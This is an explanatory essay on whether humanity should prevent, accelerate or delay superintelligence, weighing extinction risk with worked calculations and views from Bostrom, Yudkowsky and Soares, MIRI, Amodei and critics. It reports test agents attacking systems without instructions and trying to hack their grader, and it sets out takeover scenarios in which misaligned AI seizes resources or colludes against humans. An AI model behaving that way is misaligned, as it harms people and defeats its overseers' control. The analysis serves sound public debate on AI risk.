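# Preventing, Accelerating or Waiting on Superintelligence, and How the Choice Depends on Extinction Risk

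## The three options and the terms of the debate

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of thinking. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to. Its supporters expect it to cure diseases, slow aging and make the world far richer. Many researchers, and some of the people who run those companies, think it could also kill everyone. Humanity's three broad options are to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, to try to get it sooner, or to wait. Disagreement about which is best often stems from other disagreements, such as how likely extinction is, whether people not yet born count, or whether a delay would make the technology safer.

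In autumn 2026, many of the people involved treat this choice as near. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. The independent evaluator METR has since estimated this speed-up from internal data. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described AI as surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sets out the reasoning that leads many in the field to expect superintelligence soon. On this view, AI will do most of the work of AI research within a few years, the feedback will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable people, and those systems will transform the world shortly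 after they arrive. Any of these steps could fail. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote, but they still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

### What the terms cover

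Definitions of superintelligence differ in how far AI must surpass humans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, an announcement from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and persuasion but could not run a long project would meet Hardin's definition but not Scher and colleagues', so the choice of definition would affect which systems a ban covered.

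Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly human-level performance across all cognitive domains, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect AGI to come first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses both terms in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) without drawing a precise line between them, because his argument does not depend on the difference. The paper is the main attempt so far to calculate when people alive today should want superintelligence to be launched.

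The US government has added a third usage. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order covers AI in general, including chatbots already in use. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still using the old term, and Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. A federal document about "super intelligence" may therefore not be about machines that outthink humanity.

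Human extinction means the death of every human being. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. If AI systems permanently took control of the world but kept a few million people alive in comfort, that would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might also be one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by the AI itself. A pandemic that killed half the population would be neither extinction nor an existential catastrophe if the survivors recovered.

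Much of the worry concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Misalignment, loss of control and extinction are separate events, though people often treat them as one. Scher and colleagues argue that AI able to disempower humanity permanently would "plausibly" cause extinction, deliberately or as a side effect of pursuing other goals. Bostrom stresses that some or all people could survive under misaligned superintelligence, and he counts only extinction in the risk figure.

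Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone launches superintelligence by 2045 and, if they do, a 30% chance that it is misaligned and takes permanent control. Suppose also that it kills everyone in half of those cases. Given a launch, the chance of extinction is then 15%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe is at least 30%, or higher if permanent human dictatorship is also possible. The overall chance that superintelligence causes extinction by 2045 is 60% of 15%, or 9%. Three people who agreed on all these assumptions could answer "What is the risk from AI?" with 30%, 15% or 9%, depending on how they interpreted the question. Published estimates have the same problem. Scher and colleagues cite, within a few lines, a survey about "extremely bad" outcomes and a forecast of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human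 civilization", and neither is an estimate of extinction alone.

Launch is the moment someone puts superintelligence to use at scale. Launch risk is the probability that a launch on a given date kills everyone, which is the 15% in the example above. Bostrom concedes that there may be no such moment, since companies might release more capable systems step by step and gradually work them into the economy, but argues that the main trade-offs are clearer with a single date. However, a single date can make it seem that the danger starts when somebody decides to launch. In the incident that helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, a swarm of OpenAI's agents that were still being tested attacked computer systems they had no instructions to attack, and tried to hack the program grading their performance. A much more capable system could do its damage before anyone had decided whether to launch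 it.

### Preventing, accelerating and waiting

Preventing superintelligence can mean an indefinite ban or a conditional prohibition. An indefinite ban has no end date and no stated terms for lifting it. The best-known proposal for one is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a global halt. Bostrom describes their proposed treaty as unlimited in duration, but adds that they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay.

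A conditional prohibition ends once stated conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute released the leading example on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories want the prohibition to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in". One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says in a quotation given by Hardin that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures, while another, writing in Asia Times, calls it a "global ban".

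Both descriptions are defensible, because how long the prohibition lasts depends on who judges the conditions and how strictly. If scientists could never agree that superintelligence was safe, or if no evidence could settle the matter, the conditional prohibition would last as long as an indefinite one. Bostrom thinks that regulation allowing launch only after a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that anyone could specify sensible criteria precisely enough.

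Accelerating means launching superintelligence earlier than it would otherwise arrive, which is different from declining to slow it down. Suppose superintelligence would arrive in 2036 if governments did nothing. A legislator who votes against a moratorium accepts 2036, while someone who wants to accelerate funds extra data centers or research to launch in 2033. The two may oppose the same bills, but they need different arguments. The legislator only has to think that moratoriums do more harm than good, whereas the person who wants a 2033 launch has to think that three more years of benefits are worth three fewer years of safety work.

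American policy in September 2026 combined speeding AI up with declining to slow it down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House's terms for technology companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Taken alone, those terms are closer to declining to slow down. But a week earlier, Trump had argued for speed, telling the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*). It can also be hard to define "doing nothing". Bostrom points out that chip export controls, taxes on data centers and laws against layoffs would all probably slow AI somewhat, though governments may adopt or reject them for unrelated reasons.

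Waiting also comes in two forms. Under wait and see, development continues while researchers look for evidence that would justify stopping it. Kapoor and colleagues come close to this position. They want to measure AI's progress in automating AI research, for early warning, and meanwhile make society more resilient to whatever AI does. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they criticize people who treat slower AI progress as the main way to keep society safe.

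A deliberate delay postpones the launch. Amodei favors "pacing" the technology, which means slowing improvement enough for safety work to keep up while still training new models. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, but rejects a full stop as both infeasible and undesirable. Bostrom is drawn to a late pause, in which developers move quickly until they are able to launch and then hold back while they study the finished system. Because this plan can combine acceleration with delay, someone following it might oppose a slowdown this year and insist on one later.

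Wait and see can look like a conditional prohibition, since superintelligence may eventually arrive under both, but the two place the burden of proof differently. A conditional prohibition stops work until someone shows that it is safe to continue, while wait and see lets work continue until someone shows that it is unsafe.

### Why the size of the risk does not settle the choice

Whether to prevent or build superintelligence depends on more than whether the launch risk is high or low, as a simple comparison shows. The comparison is in years of life that an average person alive today can expect, and *p* stands for the launch risk.

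Never launch: years of life without superintelligence

Launch now: (1 − *p*) × years of life after a successful launch

Bostrom puts the first figure at 40 years, roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. For the second, he supposes that superintelligence would produce medicine good enough to hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching now then gives more expected years than never launching if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when the launch risk *p* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would drop to 33%.

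Even if the launch risk is fixed at 20%, the best choice depends on how good life would be with and without superintelligence. With Bostrom's figures, launching is worth 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years of life, compared with 40 for never launching. If a successful launch gave people only 48 years, launching would be worth 38.4 years, and never launching would be slightly better. Never launching would also be better if ordinary medicine could get people to 1,200 years without superintelligence. Bostrom's result depends mostly on the figure of 1,400 years, which rests on a forecast about medicine that nobody can yet test. The comparison also assumes that a life 35 times as long is 35 times as valuable, which many people would dispute.

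The value of waiting also depends on safety progress, the rate at which further work lowers the launch risk. Suppose the launch risk today is 50%, so that launching now is worth 700 expected years, and the alternative is to launch in ten years. An expectation of 40 more years corresponds to a background mortality, or yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes, of 2.5%, so about 22% of the people now alive would die during the wait. If safety work cut the risk by 10% a year, the risk would fall to about 17% by the time of the launch, and Bostrom's formula gives roughly 909 expected years, so waiting would be much better than launching now. If safety work cut the risk by only 1% a year, the risk would still be about 45% after ten years, and the expectation would drop to about 606 years, so launching immediately would be better.

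### Whose lives count

These calculations count only people who are alive today, which is a moral choice. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view, which considers only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts the lives of people who might never be born, for later work. The 97% figure therefore holds only for readers who accept the person-affecting view.

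If a ten-year delay lowered the launch risk from 11% to 10%, it would remove one percentage point of risk to about eight billion people, the equivalent of saving 80 million lives. But Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, which adds up to roughly 620 million over ten years. On the person-affecting view, those deaths weigh heavily against the delay, since superintelligence might have prevented many of them. If it would have saved more than about one in eight of those people, more lives would be lost through the delay than saved by it.

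On the impersonal view, the same delay can look worthwhile. Suppose a trillion more people will eventually live if humanity survives. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to an expected loss of ten billion lives, about sixteen times the number of people who would die during the delay.

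## The case for preventing superintelligence

On Bostrom's figures, launching superintelligence now gives people alive today more expected years of life than never launching it, unless the launch risk is above about 97%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the risk is about that high. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In *The Problem*, written independently of the book, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon.

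Other supporters of prevention are less certain. Some think even a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable, and some object mainly to a few companies taking that risk on everyone else's behalf.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction

The argument starts from how developers make AI, which is closer to growing it than designing it. To build a language model, engineers arrange billions of numbers in a mathematical structure and run an algorithm that adjusts them as it processes trillions of words. The final numbers determine how the model behaves, but nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports that it compares developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but can hardly predict its behavior from its DNA.

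Trott cautions in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that every metaphor has weaknesses and that researchers know some things about how language models work. They may learn more from interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that being able to see a problem doesn't mean being able to fix it. MIRI adds that engineers would find no separate faulty part to remove, because the persistence that makes an AI dangerous also makes it useful. Opacity is probably the least disputed part of the argument. Miotti (2026) cites Amodei's estimate in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that people understand about 3% of what happens inside AI models. But opacity only means that developers cannot be sure what they are building, and what they build might still be harmless.

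Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI's opacity is dangerous partly because a superintelligence would have goals. Having goals in their sense doesn't require feelings. The chess program Stockfish "wants" to win in that it defends its pieces, sets traps and changes its plans when an opponent gets in the way. Companies are trying to build AI that can carry out long, difficult projects, which MIRI argues demand the same persistence.

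These goals would probably miss what the developers intended, because many different goals lead to the same good behavior in training. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other...*, a page on the book's website, gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer bright colors, smooth arm movements or approving looks. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, and the difference might show only when the AI became more capable or had new options. Humans likewise evolved a taste for sugar because sweet food helped their ancestors survive, and now that sugar is plentiful, people eat enough of it to make themselves ill. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the same website, describes a similar failure in recent AI. Developers wanted chatbots to help people, but training often rewarded flattery, and some chatbots kept flattering users at risk of psychosis.

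Critics reply that AI training differs from evolution in important ways. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* likens training to breeding, in which people select the traits they want. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineer who could stop the process, check the results and devise new tests. MIRI answers with the example of a tiger trained not to eat people. The tiger has learned to link certain acts with certain outcomes, but it does not care whether its trainer lives, and the training may fail if the trainer forgets to feed it. Dogs are a better example for the critics, since breeders who wanted animals that like people largely got them. But no breeder has had to trust an animal more intelligent than humans, so dogs are only weak evidence about superintelligence.

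A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone only if it had both a reason and the means. MIRI suggests that it might want the land, energy and materials humans use, which would be useful for almost any goal, or might want to stop humans from building a rival superintelligence. MIRI also suggests that even an AI with no interest in humans might build so much industry that the waste and heat made Earth uninhabitable. To illustrate the means, MIRI imagines a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, and so do about 200 years of thinking in a week. Experiments would still take time, but MIRI expects such minds to rely on simulations and on tiny machines or engineered microbes, which allow much faster testing.

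Transformer's *Book Review* objects that the book doesn't compellingly explain why humans keep monkeys around. Economists might add that even a superior partner can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and that horses then survived only to the extent that humans were fond of them. The same is roughly true of monkeys, so the question is whether a misaligned superintelligence would care about humans even slightly. If it did, some people might live on under its control, which would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction.

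Kraus also doubts that superior intelligence guarantees victory, because AI companies and biology laboratories could tighten their security, simpler AI systems could watch for signs of scheming, and billions of other AI agents might resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to steer those agents either, so the agents might side with one another against humans. Their reply will not persuade anyone who thinks that developers can align ordinary AI agents reasonably well.

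Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail and then fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method would not work for superintelligence, because the first serious failure would leave nobody to fix it. They compare a superintelligence to a space probe, whose defects often appear only after launch. Testing beforehand has limits too. MIRI's analogy is that you cannot learn whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

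Kraus objects that the book never explains why there should be a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to kill everyone. If abilities grow gradually, each generation of AI could help researchers make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans could not tell which of its solutions were right. The philosopher Will MacAskill, in a response to *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sees no good case for being so sure that using AI to help with alignment will fall short. Part of the disagreement is about speed. MacAskill's best guess is that fully automated AI research would fit three to five years of progress into one, which would leave some time to learn from each generation. But he also gives a 10–20% chance to much larger jumps,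 which would leave far less time.

People might also see the danger coming and act in time. In the book's three-chapter story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem, but its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus found this implausible, and events have partly supported this view. By June 2026, as Miotti recounts, Anthropic had held back a model from wide release because of its hacking ability, and the US government had set up voluntary reviews of new models. By September, legislators in the US and UK had also proposed bans on superintelligence, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Society has responded to the warnings but has not stopped development.

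Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it makes no difference who builds superintelligence, because a democracy could not control it any better than a dictatorship could. MacAskill objects that stopping the leading developers would give others time to catch up, and that more of them might be racing when work resumed. MIRI agrees that a halt by cautious developers alone would fail, so it wants a worldwide one. The claim that the builder doesn't matter depends on the earlier steps of the argument. If careful developers had a reasonable chance of controlling superintelligence, it would matter a great deal whether they or someone more reckless built it first.

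Moderate doubts about each step of the argument add up. Suppose a reader is 80% sure of each of four claims, given the ones before it: developers cannot see what they are building, its goals will go wrong, it will then kill everyone, and there will be no second try. The chance that all four are true is then about 41%. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a journalist that the journalist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. To reach that figure this way, a reader would have to be about 99.9% sure of each claim. Such confidence is hard to justify for a technology that does not exist yet, but a 41% chance of extinction is still an enormous risk.

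### Why a one-in-ten chance may be enough

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, argue that governments should act even if the chance of extinction is only 10%. With 8.3 billion people alive, that amounts to 830 million expected deaths. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. A government that accepted a 10% chance of extinction would abandon the standards it applies to other risks.

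This alone does not justify a government ban, since other measures might lower the risk enough. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover somewhere between 1% and 40% and would respond with many smaller technical and political measures, including ways to slow down a sudden burst of progress. He worries that calls for a ban will distract people from these easier gains, or lead them to give up because they think a ban will never happen. But David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argued in a January essay that measures short of a ban may reduce the risk but not to an acceptable level (Krueger, 2026). Scher and colleagues agree, arguing that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, including the regulators who would have to set safety standards. However, anyone convinced of this will probably put the risk well above 10%. The weaker argument therefore still depends partly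 on the stronger one when it recommends a ban in particular.

The comparison with nuclear power also leaves out the benefits. A country can replace a reactor with other sources of electricity, but it may have no substitute for a technology that could greatly extend everyone's life. On Bostrom's figures, launching at a 10% risk gives people now alive 1,260 expected years of life. For them, even removing the risk completely would justify a wait of only a little over four years. People who find a 10% risk intolerable must reject those figures, give weight to future generations or object to the gamble for some other reason.

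The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". This position does not depend on any particular estimate of the risk. A short preamble mentions possible human extinction alongside economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and threats to national security, so people can sign without expecting extinction, which helps to explain why the signatories are so varied. According to Hardin, they include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and five Nobel laureates. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, also signed. Other signatories include the retired US admiral Mike Mullen, the former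 Irish president Mary Robinson, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and Meghan. By July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō.

### Whether anyone may take the risk for everyone

The demand for public buy-in reflects an argument about consent. A patient may reasonably agree to an operation that has a 10% chance of killing them if it is likely to give them decades of healthy life. But it would be terrible for a surgeon to perform the same operation on a stranger without asking, even if the odds were good. Similarly, a company that launches superintelligence puts billions of people at risk without their agreement. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* makes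 a similar complaint about those who want to hurry for the sake of the sick and dying. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody has asked these patients whether they would endanger their families for the chance of a cure, and nobody has asked the families.

This argument holds that a good bet does not entitle anyone to bet with other people's lives, so a calculation of expected years of life cannot answer it. But if superintelligence could have saved some of the people who die every day, then delaying it would also lead to deaths among people who have not consented. Someone with a terminal illness might gladly accept a 10% risk of extinction, and a ban would deny them that choice.

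Supporters of a ban could say that launching a deadly superintelligence kills people, while a ban only fails to save them, and many people think killing is worse. But a ban also uses the law to stop others from developing something that might save lives, much like a regulator who keeps an experimental drug from dying patients. Who bears the risk is a more important difference. A patient who takes an experimental drug mostly endangers themselves, whereas a launch would endanger healthy people, people who object, and children too young to have a view.

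Requiring unanimous consent would rule out both launching superintelligence and banning it. It would also rule out air travel, since planes occasionally crash on people who never agreed to the risk. A workable requirement would have to apply only to large risks and allow some kind of collective decision. "Public buy-in" seems to mean something like this, but the Statement does not explain whose approval would count, how anyone would measure it, or whether most of humanity could commit the rest. The institute polled people in the US, so its results do not show what people elsewhere would accept. If the public did agree to a launch, the consent argument would no longer be a reason to prevent it.

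### The lives that a ban would cost

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that superintelligence could bring cures much sooner and that, if it were safe, delaying it would lead to more deaths. Their main reply is that a superintelligence built in a hurry would kill the sick along with everyone else, so delaying it would not deprive them of cures.

How far this is true depends on the launch risk. Suppose a successful launch would save all of the roughly 62 million people who die each year. If the launch risk is 95%, launching now has only a 5% chance of saving them, so a year's delay loses about 3 million expected lives. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the launch risk by about 0.04 percentage points. If the launch risk is 10%, a year's delay loses about 56 million expected lives and must lower the risk by nearly 0.7 points to be worthwhile. The reply is therefore convincing for people who put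 the launch risk near 95%, but much less so for those who would ban superintelligence over a 10% risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that medicine can advance without superintelligence. They mention gene therapy and cancer vaccines, and they support narrow AI that speeds up medical research. For people who will die before the cures arrive, they recommend brain preservation, in the hope that later doctors can revive them. Several signatories of the Statement also want AI tools for curing diseases but see no need for superintelligence.

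Ordinary research will save some of the people who would otherwise die because of a ban, but probably not all of them, since the authors themselves expect superintelligence to work far faster. Brain preservation is much more speculative, because nobody has revived a preserved brain. Most people who die during a ban also would not have arranged to have their brains preserved. A ban may restrict some narrow AI too, as Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed halt would give up some beneficial AI capabilities.

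### How long a prohibition would last

Most of the leading advocates want to postpone superintelligence rather than rule it out forever. The Statement's prohibition ends when its conditions are met. MIRI wants a halt at least until scientists agree that they can build superintelligence without destroying humanity, and Scher and colleagues would wait until the risks are under control, which they think could take decades. Yudkowsky and Soares call the choice between now and never a false one, and write that it would be a "great tragedy" if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. Some signatories are less keen on the technology. The actor Stephen Fry and the historian Yuval Noah Harari both describe superintelligence as unnecessary, although the Statement they signed would eventually allow it.

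Krueger demands more than the Statement does. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Krueger welcomed the idea but told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*, that the world needs an "immediate, indefinite international moratorium" on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. This moratorium would stop companies from building any AI more powerful than today's, whereas the Statement would prohibit only superintelligence. The broader ban matters if nobody can tell in advance which system will be superintelligent.

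In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), published that month, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, similarly urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Miotti had argued in June that better algorithms and chips might, within a few years, let developers build superintelligence with too few resources for anyone to detect. MIRI also rejects waiting, arguing that nobody can predict when AI will pass the point of no return. If Miotti and MIRI are right, a government that waits for clear proof of danger may get it too late for a ban to work.

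MIRI thinks aligning superintelligence could easily take several generations of researchers, so a ban that starts now could last a long time. At the background mortality of 2.5% a year used earlier, about 70% of people now alive would die within fifty years, so for most of them a conditional ban of that length would be little different from a permanent one.

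## The case for building it sooner

A fifty-year ban on superintelligence would outlast most people now alive, and some writers conclude that humanity should hurry instead. Some want to save people who are dying now, or think that fairness to the old, the sick and the poor requires speed. Others fear nuclear war, engineered pandemics or a Chinese victory more than they fear superintelligence. These reasons can support different policies. For example, people who worry about China want the United States to build superintelligence first, which may not matter much to people who worry about cancer patients.

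### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom argues that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone will eventually die of disease and old age. He is replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, who warn that everyone will die if anyone builds it.

Bostrom is also answering Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy, who argued in 2023 that building superintelligence was riskier than Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, a player has about a 17% chance of dying, and anyone who refuses to play is unharmed. He thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease who can expect to live only a few more months without a bypass operation. The operation might kill the patient, but it could also give them many more years in better health. Accepting a 17% risk of death could therefore be sensible for the patient, even though it would be absurd in Russian roulette.

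The analogy is a useful reminder that doing nothing is dangerous too. A patient might wait because a better surgeon may come along, but the disease gets worse in the meantime. Bostrom's patient has months to live, though, whereas the average person has about 40 years. If surgeons were improving quickly, a patient with 40 years left would have good reason to put the operation off. Surgeons can also tell patients how earlier operations went, but nobody has ever launched a superintelligence, so every figure for the launch risk is partly a guess.

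When individuals die, humanity survives through their children, but a failed launch of superintelligence would kill everyone. One commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that earlier generations, who were just as certain to die, would by the same reasoning have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and would probably have wiped humanity out. This slightly overstates the problem, because on Bostrom's figures a gamble is worth taking only if it has at least a 3% chance of success, which rules out most supposed routes to immortality. But on the same figures, people in 1900 should have accepted a 95% chance of extinction for a 5% chance of living 1,400 years.

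The analogy is weakest on consent, because humanity has not given it as a heart patient can. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected in another comment that Bostrom's analysis leaves out the patient's own preferences and lets a social planner choose the timing. People may want their children to be happy, or the world to continue, or to live in a world they understand, and a count of healthy years leaves out much of this. Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably still make the final decision, and that studying the trade-offs can help whoever has to choose.

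The mathematician Olle Häggström was not satisfied with that. His *Full speed ahead!* (2026) attacks both Bostrom and Amodei. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He finds Bostrom's silence on this "shockingly elitist".

Häggström also doubts that people would want the trade Bostrom describes. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, and would find the question absurd. This is a guess, not a survey result, and some people might refuse only because they don't believe anyone could extend their lives that long. But if people understood the offer and still turned it down, going ahead for their own good would be an extreme kind of paternalism.

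Häggström also complains that the focus on people alive today works as a "deniability clause". Bostrom can make a case for speed and, when someone objects, say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does say something like this. He wrote in the comments that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and he says in the paper that he is not recommending any particular policy. Yet the paper ends by summarizing its findings in a slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which many readers will take as advice.

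Häggström is less fair on some points. He notes that Bostrom sometimes recommends launching immediately at a 95% risk. In Bostrom's basic model, this happens only if safety work makes no progress, so waiting would gain nothing. Bostrom also favors a short late pause in many cases, so "full speed ahead" describes only the first part of his plan.

### Who can least afford to wait

The best launch date for a person depends partly on how long they can expect to live. Suppose launching superintelligence today has a 20% risk of killing everyone, and ten more years of safety work would cut the risk to 10%. An 80-year-old with a 50% chance of living another ten years has an 80% chance of benefiting from a launch today, but only a 45% chance if the launch is delayed. For a 20-year-old with a 99% chance of surviving the decade, the figures are 80% and 89%. If each considers only their own prospects,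 the older person should prefer to launch now and the younger one to wait.

Bostrom adds that people whose lives are going badly have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. This matters especially to prioritarians, who think a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. In a group with five of the 20-year-olds for every 80-year-old, waiting is better if everyone counts equally, because the five young people together gain about 45 percentage points and the old person loses 35. If the old person's interests count double, that loss counts as 70 points and launching now is better.

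Bostrom finds that the average person in a poor country has fewer years left to live than the average person in a rich one, and so less time to wait. Poor countries' younger populations narrow this gap but do not close it. The bigger problem is that the benefits might not reach them. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but his paper does not examine the issue. If rejuvenation treatments took twenty years to reach poor countries, people there would face the same risk from an early launch as everyone else but would be the last to benefit.

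Prioritarians also have to decide what makes someone badly off. If the worst off are those who have lived the fewest years, children come first, and children have time to wait. Bostrom rejects this measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic disease that will kill them at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. It seems wrong to say that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because they have lived fewer years.

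A more serious objection is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. On this view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living much longer adds little, like pouring into a full cup. Centuries of extra life would then lose most of their value, although better health would still count. The young would have the strongest claim, because they have not yet had their 70 years and would lose them in a failed launch. An 80-year-old would have no special claim to an early launch. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would then be significantly later.

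He thinks the view confuses old age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that usually come with it. If people regained their health and their friends stayed alive, there would be no obvious reason for life to stop being valuable at 70. He also cites a 1998 study by Joel Tsevat and colleagues, who asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions for the patients underestimated how reluctant the patients would be to give up time.

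The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives more than others assume. It is much weaker evidence about the value of living to 1,000, and none of the patients had to endanger their grandchildren to get more time. Additional years could also keep adding value to a life after 70 without doing so forever. If they stopped adding value at 150, a 30-year-old would have 120 valuable years to gain from a successful launch instead of 1,400. Never launching would then be the better choice once the launch risk passed about 67%, instead of 97%.

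### Getting through a dangerous period faster

Superintelligence might also protect humanity from other threats. Bostrom suggests that it could counter new bioweapons or help countries avoid war. If so, delaying it would leave humanity without that protection for longer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give a more general argument for speed. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI employee. Their model covers technology as a whole, and it starts from the fact that some dangerous technologies already exist, so standing still is not safe. At its simplest:

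Total risk from a stage of technology ≈ yearly risk during that stage × years spent in it

A stage with a yearly risk of 0.1% has a total risk of about 10% if it lasts 100 years, but only about 5% if humanity gets through it in 50. Returning to the technology of 1924 might make each year safer, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

Moving faster helps only if the yearly risk of catastrophe eventually falls toward zero. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain eventually, however fast humanity moves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the risk to fall because people become willing to pay more for safety as they get richer. A poor society needs its income for food and housing, while a rich one can give up some luxuries without much hardship and has a more valuable future to protect. Risk would therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern called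 a Kuznets curve, which economists have also proposed for pollution. In the model, this makes long-term survival possible only if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people get richer.

In one worked example, the yearly risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1% today and starts to fall around the middle of this century. Humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Leaping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten years of danger.

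The argument assumes that danger comes from living with a technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk. Danger may instead come from introducing a technology, which they call transition risk. Suppose humanity develops technology twice as fast. It then spends half as long at each stage, which halves the state risk. But it still carries out the same number of dangerous experiments, so if each is as dangerous as before, the total transition risk stays the same. If rushing makes each experiment twice as dangerous, the total doubles.

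Launch risk is a transition risk, and a small increase in it could outweigh the benefit of avoiding ten years of state risk. In the worked example, launching ten years earlier makes survival about 1.1% more likely in relative terms. If the earlier launch also raised launch risk from 10% to 11%, the chance of surviving the launch would fall from 90% to 89%, cancelling the gain.

The model also assumes that safety measures speed up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective tools and policies instead improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Many supporters of a ban have a similar fear, that AI's abilities will advance faster than research on how to control it.

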